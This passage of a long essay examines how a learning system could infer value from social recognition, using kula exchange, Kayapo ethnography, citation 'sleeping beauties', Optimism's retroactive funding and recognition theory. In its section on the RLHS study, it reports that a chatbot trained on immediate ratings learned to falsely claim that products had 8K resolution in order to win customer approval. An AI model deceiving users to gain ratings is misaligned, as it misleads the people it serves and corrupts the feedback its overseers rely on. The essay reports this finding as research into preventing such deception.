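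On the evidential reading, these private verdicts are the best data a learner could get. On the motivational reading, they are useful but leave out how much people want to agree with their neighbours. On the constitutive reading, they leave out the public recognition that makes the shell valuable. A Gawan who judges a nameless shell alone can say whether he likes its colour and shape, but those are not mainly what people compete over in the kula. Someone who holds this reading would use private verdicts to explain how a village reached its opinion, but would still treat the public opinion as the shell's value. If one village settles at 93% and another at 7%, the shell is valuable in the first and not in the second, even though people in both have the same private tastes.

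## Recognition that arrives late

If only 7% of people in a village praise a shell this year, more people there may praise it thirty years from now. A learner therefore has to decide how long to watch before it records that something lacks social recognition.

In the kula, the return for a gift takes months or years, according to *The Kula Ring* (2020), because the partner first has to obtain something of equal value. Fame can take even longer and may keep growing after the giver dies. Scientists and artists also sometimes wait decades for fame.

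### Watching for one year

Suppose that half of all acts eventually win recognition and the other half never do. For the half that do, suppose the delay is exponential with an average of ten years, which means that an act still waiting has the same chance of recognition next year however long it has waited already. After t years, the share of all acts that people have recognised is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

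| Years of watching | Recognised so far | Share of the rest that people will recognise later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| 30 | 47.5% | 4.7% |

A designer who assumes that acts still unrecognised after one year will never be recognised mislabels nearly half of them. Watching a million acts instead of a thousand wouldn't help, because the error comes from the length of the study.

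Statisticians call such records *censored*. The observation ended before the event could happen, so the learner knows only that the delay is longer than a year. Survival models, which medical researchers use when many patients are still alive at the end of a trial, take account of exactly that much. An act that won recognition after t years enters the calculation through the probability of a delay of t. An act still unrecognised after T years enters through the probability of getting that far without recognition:

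S(T) = (1 − p) + p × e^(−T/m)

Here p is the share of acts that people ever recognise and m is the average delay. The term (1 − p) covers acts that people will never recognise, and the other term covers acts that they will recognise but haven't yet. The learner chooses the p and m that make the whole record most probable, and doesn't need to label any act "no".

A short study limits even this method. The table compares three invented populations.

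| Ever recognised | Average delay | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 years | 4.9% | 39% | 78% |
| 50% | 10 years | 4.8% | 32% | 48% |
| 25% | 5 years | 4.5% | 22% | 25% |

Of 1,000 acts, the learner should expect 49 to win recognition in the first year if people will eventually recognise all of them, 48 in an intermediate case, and 45 if people will eventually recognise only a quarter. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about seven, so the learner can't tell from the first year which case it is in.

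The problem is worse if the delay depends on status. Suppose people eventually recognise half of each person's acts, but recognition takes two years on average for leading men and thirty for unknown men. After one year, people have recognised 20% of leading men's acts and 1.6% of unknown men's. The learner can record status and fit a separate curve to each group. But it would also see 1.6% if people only ever recognised 4% of unknown men's acts, at the same pace as leading men's. Without decades of data, a survival model can't distinguish slow recognition from rare recognition.

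Records of unknown people also tend to end sooner. A museum keeps a famous painter's canvases, while the family of an unknown painter may throw the work away. Standard survival models assume that when a record ends is unrelated to how soon recognition would have come. If the family threw the work away because nobody admired it, that assumption is false, and the surviving data would not reveal the mistake.

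The constant rate is also a simplification. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) recounts Anthony van Raan's 2004 finding that a paper's chance of revival falls rapidly the longer scientists almost completely ignore it.

### Sleeping beauties

Van Raan called a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts a burst of attention after years of neglect. Science is a good place to look for late recognition because citations are dated acknowledgements, and the records go back more than a century. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) examined 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences.

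Earlier researchers had to decide how many years of neglect and how many later citations made a sleeping beauty. Ke and colleagues avoided these thresholds with a "beauty coefficient", B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. For each year t up to the best one, they take the gap between the line ℓ(t) and the actual citations c(t), divide it by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results:

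B = Σ (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

If citations rise steadily along the line, B is 0. If nobody cites a paper until its tenth year, when ten people do, and that is its most-cited year, B is 45. The next table shows five of the fifteen papers with the highest scores.

| Paper | Published | Citations took off | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
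| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Wilson on statistical inference | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

Einstein was already famous in 1935, so an author's status doesn't always shorten the wait for recognition. Ke and colleagues suggest that a topic can be premature no matter who introduces it.

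They conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because the scores form a continuous range with no natural gap between ordinary and extreme papers. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) still describes delayed recognition as more or less rare. These claims are compatible, because most papers peak early, but even 1% of 22.4 million is over 220,000 papers. The top 1% starts at a B of about 33, so it would include even the invented paper with ten quiet years.

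Early popularity that reinforces itself can't easily explain these histories. Ke and colleagues simulated physics citations by assuming that papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have. The simulated scores covered a much narrower range than the real ones.

Late recognition usually comes from other disciplines. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. For example, in 1977 an anthropology journal published Wayne Zachary's analysis of how a small group split up. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, until network scientists began using Zachary's group to test their algorithms. A learner that observed only anthropologists would have missed that recognition.

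Different audiences also recognize work at different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated one beauty coefficient from citations in papers and another from citations in patents, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between them. A learner would therefore need a separate delay, as well as a separate score, for each audience.

The dates may be misleading. In 11 of the top 15 cases, citations took off between 1997 and 2007, which seems suspicious for papers published across half a century. Perhaps new fields suddenly needed old methods, or old papers became easier to find online. Chemists may also have used Freundlich's work for decades without citing the original. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that citation habits make it hard to compare papers of different ages.

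Their data are also censored. The full database held about 35 million papers, and they left out the nearly 13 million that nobody had cited by 2011, some of which may yet be recognized.

### Judging with simulated hindsight

It can take decades to find out whether an assistant's advice was good, which is too long to wait for a rating. But people who rate a chatbot's advice straight after a conversation have to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to simulate what the user does next and what comes of it, then showing the evaluator the simulated outcome before they give a rating.

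Their main test used a chatbot as a shopping assistant. A customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution can learn what three televisions offer only by asking the chatbot. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. During training, a larger language model played the customer, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but utility fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K when they didn't.

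Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one was misleading its customers. This is strong evidence that even a brief delay before the rating can matter a great deal.

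A simulator gives much weaker evidence about recognition than about a product's features. Liang and colleagues show that the simulator needn't be accurate to remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead, as long as it doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the customer. But an inaccurate simulator can still reward bad advice. Whether a television has 8K doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the reputation of an armshell in thirty years depends partly on people who aren't born yet, and a model trained on today's writing will probably give them today's opinions. It's hard to believe that a simulator trained on everything written by 1906 would have predicted that scientists would cite Freundlich in 2002. Liang and colleagues accept that longer and more complicated chains of events will need a different kind of simulation.

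### Paying after the fact

An institution can also wait for real outcomes and then pay. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Optimism, a project that builds on Ethereum, proposed funding public goods such as free software this way. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes Buterin's premise that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". The funder has to promise to pay before the work is done, so that people have a reason to do it. *Retroactive public goods funding* explains that a "Results Oracle" makes this promise in the original proposal.

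Optimism gave away over $100 million in four rounds of retroactive funding, according to Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025) in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*. The voters were a small group with a good reputation in the community, and each had one equal vote.

In the third round, more than 100 voters had 643 projects to consider, and each voted on about 200 on average. Better-known projects tended to get higher median votes. Cervone (2024), in *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*, warned that the process could become a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges pick what they expect the others to pick. Optimism was unhappy that the top 20% of projects by fee revenue had received only 5% of the rewards, though revenue is only one measure of usefulness.

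The fifth round gave each of 111 voters a single category of 20 to 30 projects, which should have made comparison easier. But Cervone reports in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that 80% of them gave money to every project in their category, and that the rewards were spread more evenly than in any earlier round. About half the voters were technical experts. The software project go-ethereum received 235,000 tokens, and would have received 146,000 more if the experts' votes alone had counted. After seeing both sets of results, about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts' allocation.

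Cervone concludes that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying how much more. This is a problem for a learner that needs a numerical reward, but less of a problem for one that learns from comparisons. People can also disagree about the order. Open Source Observer found that regular voters and invited guests in the sixth round preferred very different projects. By the seventh season, Optimism was asking people to vote on scoring formulas instead of projects, as cerv1.eth describes in *Retro Funding S7*.

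Voters also had reasons to misreport their opinions. Briman and colleagues prove that under each of the rules from the first four rounds, a voter could sometimes get a better result by doing so. The second round, for example, averaged the votes. Suppose nine voters give a project 5% of their tokens, and a tenth thinks it deserves 10%. If the tenth votes honestly, the average is 5.5%, but a vote of 55% raises it to 10%. Briman and colleagues add that voters may also consider how their votes will look to the community.

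In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would stop for at least a year so that the organisation could concentrate on its core software. This decision is not evidence for or against judging value in hindsight. But Cervone reviewed the first two years of results and found no data showing that paying afterwards had produced better outcomes than other methods. The programme also couldn't test hindsight over several decades, because Ethereum is only about a decade old.

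### When the standard changes

Waiting longer has another drawback besides the delay, because the people who eventually judge an act may use a different standard from the people who saw it.

In 1915–18, Malinowski found kula traders exchanging armshells for necklaces. Swadling and Bence (2016), in *Changes in kula valuables and related supply linkages*, used museum collections, old photographs and documents to show that in 1855 people on Woodlark Island (Muyuw) exchanged necklaces for circular boar's tusks instead. A learner that had observed Woodlark perfectly in 1855 would have been wrong about the most important tokens two generations later.

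Curti's 1862 paper, *The Island of Muyu or Woodlark in Oceania*, describes part of the older standard. Curti, a lawyer in Milan, relied on the missionary Carlo Salerio, who had lived on the island. Nobles of the first rank wore an ornament hung with real boar's tusks, while those of the second rank wore shell imitations. To win such a rank, a man had to make what the islanders called great *butun*, or hubbub, by feeding many guests, raising pigs, giving generously, and exchanging tusks and red shell beads. Because Curti's account is second-hand and he wrote about the islanders with contempt, it is probably more reliable on their ornaments than on their motives.

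The tokens people use can also depend on supply. Swadling, Torrence and colleagues (2020), in *Conus armshells in British New Guinea*, report a severe shortage of armshells in the late nineteenth century, caused by plentiful trade goods and a steep rise in the number of armshells required for a marriage around Port Moresby. Their finding doesn't explain why armshells replaced tusks on Woodlark, but it is a reason not to assume that a new standard reflects better judgement.

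To estimate long delays with a survival model, a learner needs old acts whose recognition has had time to arrive. But people judged many of those acts by standards that have since changed, and most of the acts they have judged by today's standard are too recent to show long delays.

The learner also has to decide which generation's recognition to follow. It could follow the people alive at the time of the act. This suits the motivational reading, since those were the people a giver in 1855 could hope to impress. However, this choice would permanently undervalue work that contemporaries ignored.

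Following the latest generation's judgment would correct that. On the evidential reading, this makes sense if later people know more and apply the same standard, as may be the case when a scientific method finally proves useful. It makes less sense for tusks, since an islander in 1915 wasn't better informed than one in 1855 about whether a tusk should outrank an armshell. Future generations may also disagree with the latest one.

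A designer might prefer to add up recognition from every generation, but the total depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 per year, praise that arrives after 50 years counts for about half of one per cent of praise today, so sleeping beauties would be almost worthless. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 61%. With no discounting, recognition over a long enough future could outweigh recognition from everyone who knew the person.

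Some people do act for posterity, and a learner could ask them whose judgement they have in mind. It could also adapt the moral graph, following a new standard only if people judge that adopting it made them wiser. But only living people could make that judgement, so it would exclude those who preferred tusks.

On the constitutive reading, there may be no single answer, because the tusk, like the painting once attributed to Rembrandt, had different values at different times. The learner would then also need to record the standard people were using for each acknowledgement, and it should never overwrite an old verdict with a new one. An assistant would still have to choose which generation's standard to apply whenever it gave advice.

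The choice may matter less than it seems for the man with the armshell. His partners want armshells today, and their grandchildren may want something else. But feeding guests and giving generously brought a man renown in Salerio's account of Woodlark, and again in Munn's account of Gawa more than a century later. If he wants his name to last, he should probably rely more on his generosity than on the shell, although accounts of two islands are thin evidence for advice about the next hundred years.

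## When recognition is withheld or misplaced

Advising the man with the armshell to rely on his generosity is problematic because the garden produce that wins a host renown on Gawa belongs to women. A learner could measure his renown perfectly and still be wrong to treat it as the measure of what he and the women had done.

### The house and the plaza

The Kayapo case is the clearest example, because Turner describes where the work happens as well as where the honour goes. He calls the household the "workshop" where the Kayapo produce people. It consists of related women with their husbands, their unmarried sons, and their married daughters' husbands and children. A young husband lives with his wife's family and must defer to her parents. Her father can keep the couple there because he controls his daughter and has the village's support. Turner several times saw chiefs refuse to let a young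 man take his bride out of her mother's house.

Graeber treats the family cycle as the unit of labour. A couple spend one cycle raising children to marriageable age. In the next, their daughters and sons-in-law raise the grandchildren, and this work makes the older couple heads of an extended family, a status they could not have reached alone. They can then claim honour in the plaza, where senior women keen at public events, senior men make speeches and chiefs perform the most prestigious chants. Even a man without daughters becomes an elder, because the younger generation's work moves his whole age group up. A complete record of his own household would therefore not show whose work his honour came from.

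A camera in the plaza would miss nearly all of this. It would do no better at a naming ceremony, because a child's own parents may not give the name. Suppose that raising a girl until her naming takes 20,000 hours of other people's time. Her mother spends 12,000 of those hours and her father's sister spends 100, but the aunt gives the name. A learner that credits whoever gives the token of recognition, in this case the name, will credit the aunt.

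Counting hours would instead give the mother 120 times as much credit. But hours aren't obviously the right measure either, since there would be no beautiful name without the aunt. If removing either woman would destroy the whole result, the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing what people produce together, would give them half each. The learner needs records from the house to see that there is anything to divide, but it can't learn from those records which rule to use.

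Turner calls the system exploitation but adds that the hierarchy is "revolving", because juniors become seniors and a deferential son-in-law can expect sons-in-law of his own. A learner that watched for one year would see one group working for another group's honour. Over fifty years, it would see many of the juniors later receive honour themselves. People who die young receive none of this honour, and women receive less than men because they can become dominant at home but, according to Graeber, never in the politics of the plaza.

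The people who do the work may also not think anyone has wronged them. In Mount Hagen, women raise the pigs that men give away in ceremonies, and the anthropologist Lisette Josephides argued that the ceremonies hide the women's labour. Strathern objected that people there don't believe work gives anyone a claim to the product. She added that, by Josephides' reasoning, women must be exploiting men too, because women control crops that men help to grow. Graeber replies that Strathern considers only particular pigs and crops. He argues that by raising pigs, women also maintain the public world in which men make their names, and which largely excludes women. His reply seems good, but it is an analyst's judgement, and a learner that searched Mount Hagen for complaints about the pigs might not find any.

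### Work that passes for love

Graeber extends the argument to countries where people sell their labour. Housework and childcare are the most common unpaid work there, and politicians invoke "family values" more than any others. He writes in his 2013 essay that people imagine the reward for this work largely as love, or as the chance to play with their grandchildren later. The market connects homes with workplaces but hides each from the other, so a shopper can't see who made a shirt and an employer can't see who brought up a worker. A learner trained on prices and wages wouldn't see who did this work either.

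Paid work also became a source of standing in its own right. In *Labour*, Honneth describes how people in capitalist societies came to see earning a living as proof of freedom and independence. He credits Hegel with the best account of this change, in which every member of civil society "is somebody", though he inserts the word "male" in brackets.

The feminist writer Silvia Federici attacked the idea of care as love in *Wages Against Housework* (1975), which opens with "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work." She argued that society had made housework look like a natural expression of women's character, so nobody saw it as work. Demanding a wage, she thought, would make it visible and give women a way to refuse it. Her argument raises a problem for inferring values from revealed preference. If a mother gets up every night for a crying baby, a learner will infer that she prefers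 getting up to staying in bed, but it can't tell whether she would want the job if someone else could realistically do it.

To detect unrecognized work in a home, a learner would need time diaries from everyone in the house and records of what each person gave up to be there. It would also learn a lot from what happens when people refuse to do the work. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of women in Iceland stopped work for a day, including housework and childcare, and many fathers had to take their children to work. The ordinary days before the strike had provided little evidence of how much depended on the women.

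### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. One can also ask whether an audience honours an act because it is valuable, or whether the act is valuable because the audience honours it.

Suppose a woman secretly pays off her neighbour's debt. The neighbour thinks the bank made a mistake, and the woman dies without telling anyone. She took care to avoid recognition, whereas the man whose armshell sank in the night lost his by accident. Many people would say that the secrecy makes her act better, but a learner that promoted recognition would have a reason to tell the neighbour.

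Audiences also honour things that seem bad. The German students who fought duels won esteem for wounding one another. In a much worse example, Turner describes several Kayapo ceremonies in which men collectively have sex with designated women, which he calls socially sanctioned rape. In one initiation rite, young men take the boys' aunts and grandmothers from the line of dancers, supposedly to bring the boys happiness. Turner writes that many of the women seemed not unwilling, but that it was presumed men would use force against a woman who refused. A learner that recorded only the public ceremony could easily count all this as value.

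The strict constitutive reading gets both kinds of case wrong. It gives the kindness no value because nobody knew of it, and it counts the violence as valuable because the participants approved of it. The looser reading might give the kindness value by allowing the woman to imagine an audience, or to be her own. But then almost any act that somebody thinks about has an audience, and the theory has little content. The looser reading also doesn't correct the strict reading's mistake about the violence.

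The evidential reading does better because recognition, as a sign of value, can be absent or misleading. But the learner must work out why it misleads. If people's mistakes were random, more witnesses would help. In Turner's example, the people with most reason to object are women who expect men to use force, so asking more men would add approval but little information. The motivational reading avoids this problem altogether because it is only the claim that people want recognition, but it leaves the designer to decide whether to help men win honour by violence.

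Graeber answers that the value was in a sense already there in the labour. This works well for the unthanked carer but badly for the duel. Students put years of practice into fencing, but the share of a society's energy that goes into something shows how important it is to people, not whether it is good.

The anthropologists could fairly reply that they never claimed otherwise. Turner describes what the Kayapo value without endorsing all of it. The objection is much stronger against a designer who gives a machine such a description as a goal.

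### Recognition that others owe

The German philosopher Axel Honneth's theory of recognition can explain why an audience is wrong. He argues that people need three kinds of recognition to develop a sound relation to themselves: love from those close to them, equal respect under the law, and esteem for what they contribute. Other people can therefore owe somebody recognition and fail to give it. In *Redistribution or Recognition?* (Fraser and Honneth, 2003), a book-length debate with the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, Honneth begins from how people experience injustice.

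On this view, a learner would look for complaints, refusals and demands. For example, students in Britain occupied dozens of universities after the 2008 financial crash. According to Graeber, the first demand in every occupation was for recognition that education is a value in itself, not an economic good. A learner trained on students' degree choices and later earnings would have missed this demand.

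Housework is a difficult case for Honneth because families treat it as love, while labour markets don't reward it as a contribution. Basaure analyses domestic work in these terms and concludes that equality should take priority over both love and achievement. On that view, the learner must check both whether a mother feels loved and whether the rest of the household does a fair share of the work.

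A demand for recognition doesn't prove that anyone owes it. The duelling students demanded recognition too. The anthropologist Don Kalb points out in *Constituent Imagination versus the Law of Value* (2021) that the populist right also talks about values, and loudly calls for restoring white, male and majority dominance. The learner needs some test for telling which demands are justified.

Fraser's test is whether a society's ranking of people stops anyone from taking part as an equal. *Participatory parity and self-realisation* explains that this test makes no reference to anyone's psychology. The demand to restore male dominance fails because it would keep women from participating as equals. Some of Fraser's disagreement with Honneth is over the meaning of "recognition". The same paper notes that Fraser uses the word narrowly, to mean equal status, while Honneth uses it to mean acknowledging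 the value of others.

In *From Redistribution to Recognition?*, Fraser complains that cultural recognition has displaced redistribution as the goal of politics, while people remain very unequal in income, leisure, health care and even how much they eat. In her debate with Honneth, she gives the example of a skilled worker who loses his job because a speculative merger closes the factory, which can happen without anyone despising him. Honneth replies that economic arrangements already contain judgements about whose contribution deserves reward. His argument works well for the low pay of carers, but Fraser's fits the factory closure better.

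In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser also objects to treating recognition as the repair of a group's damaged identity. She argues that this encourages people to treat groups as fixed things. A learner could easily make that mistake by assigning each person to a group and then looking up what the group supposedly wants.

A learner that followed Honneth would therefore listen to people who feel slighted, and might overlook somebody who had learned to expect nothing. One that followed Fraser would check laws, wages, free time and who gets to speak, so it could detect exclusion even if nobody complained. But it might miss a grandmother who can take part in public life as an equal and whose family never thanks her.

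### A better audience

Another reply is to ask what a better audience would recognise. Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who judges conduct without taking sides. A spectator who also knew all the facts would presumably admire the secret kindness and condemn the violence. But the learner can't observe such a spectator. It would have to simulate one with the knowledge and sympathies that the designer put in, so the resulting judgments would depend mostly on the designer's standards and very little on recognition.

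A wider audience of real people is easier to observe. The learner could speak privately with the women from the ceremony, or ask grown children to name the people who looked after them. This audience would have to include people like D, whose praise counted for nothing in the calculation of standing. But some people have no audience. A man who looks after his mother through severe dementia may do so unseen, because she forgets each act and nobody visits. A learner could find out about him only from something like a time diary or a care worker's notes.

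Outsiders can be worse judges than insiders. Curti wrote about Woodlark Islanders with contempt, and an audience with enough people like him would dismiss the boar's tusks along with everything else. Widening the audience also takes away some people's privacy. To learn of the secret kindness, the learner has to uncover what the woman chose to hide, and it should then probably not reveal it.

### Weighing recognition against harm

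The most practical reply is to treat recognition as evidence and consider it alongside people's welfare and rights. A learner would collect records of health, injuries and incomes and evidence of consent, as well as praise. It would value the secret kindness for the debt it removed. It would count the esteem a duel brought in the duel's favor and the wounds against it.

Adding recognition and welfare into a single score is dangerous. Suppose each admirer adds 1 point to a duel and a death subtracts 10,000. A fatal duel with 10,001 admirers then has a positive score, and a system that can recruit admirers can justify almost anything. A larger penalty only raises the number of admirers needed. A safer design would treat rights as limits that no amount of praise can override, and weigh recognition against welfare only within those limits.

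The designer then has to decide which rights to include. Honneth would add that legal rights are themselves a form of recognition that people had to struggle for. A list of rights from one period may therefore leave out people who were still struggling for that recognition, though this doesn't make the rights arbitrary.

### Who controls the arenas

Graeber, like Turner, thinks arguments over what counts as value are at the heart of politics, so he asks who controls the institutions through which actions gain public recognition. His example is the unpaid internship. In the United States, people who want to work in the arts, charities or investigative journalism often have to work without pay for a year or two, which excludes most people from poor families. In his view, a truck driver's son from Wyoming is more likely to become a millionaire than a drama critic for the *New York Times*.

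A learner that studied career choices might conclude that the truck driver's son cares more about money than about theatre. To correct this, it would need data on people who never entered an arena, including what entry would have cost them. *Equality, Identity and Social Justice* similarly argues that economic disadvantage keeps people from participating equally in public life and in the making of culture. Graeber proposes that everyone should have equal power to decide what they believe is important. That is a goal for a society, and it gives a learner no way to combine people's different views of what is important.

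Kalb thinks Graeber's theory can't explain who has this power. Kalb's *No Outside?* (2025) calls the theory "emic, particularistic, and idealist", meaning roughly that it takes the participants' point of view, stays with particular places and explains too much by people's ideas. In Kalb's account, Graeber treats value as something people consciously choose when they imagine a better life, whereas Marx's "law of value" operates without their choice or awareness. Competition forces firms to raise productivity, and workers, cities and regions that fall behind lose investment, whatever people there value. Kalb also objects that Graeber leaves out capital and labour and ignores hegemony, the process by which people come to accept their rulers' ideas as common sense.

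Kalb overstates some of this. Graeber's chapter on the Kayapo is largely about labour, though mostly the labour of raising people. Kalb also says that none of Graeber's work anticipated the rise of the nationalist right, but in his 2005 preface Graeber tries to explain why many working-class Americans supported George W. Bush, arguing that they resented an educated elite who had closed off the most meaningful careers to them. Kalb is right, though, that the theory explains little about how the pressure to accumulate capital affects what people can value in practice.

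Kalb proposes to study "value regimes", in which these economic pressures and people's desires and demands push against each other. He gives no method for measuring one, but the idea implies that a learner should also record who owns an arena, who pays for it and who can close it. Graeber notes that cities such as Baltimore were reorganising around hospitals and universities, which he regards as factories for producing people. Suppose the owners of such a hospital shut it to earn a better return elsewhere. A learner that had recorded only recognition would have data on how much patients admired the nurses, but no basis for predicting the closure.

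A company that deploys a value learner could have similar control over an arena. It would choose which acknowledgements the system counts and could change that choice without asking the people whose standing depends on it. Their complaints would be useful data, but the company could choose not to collect them.
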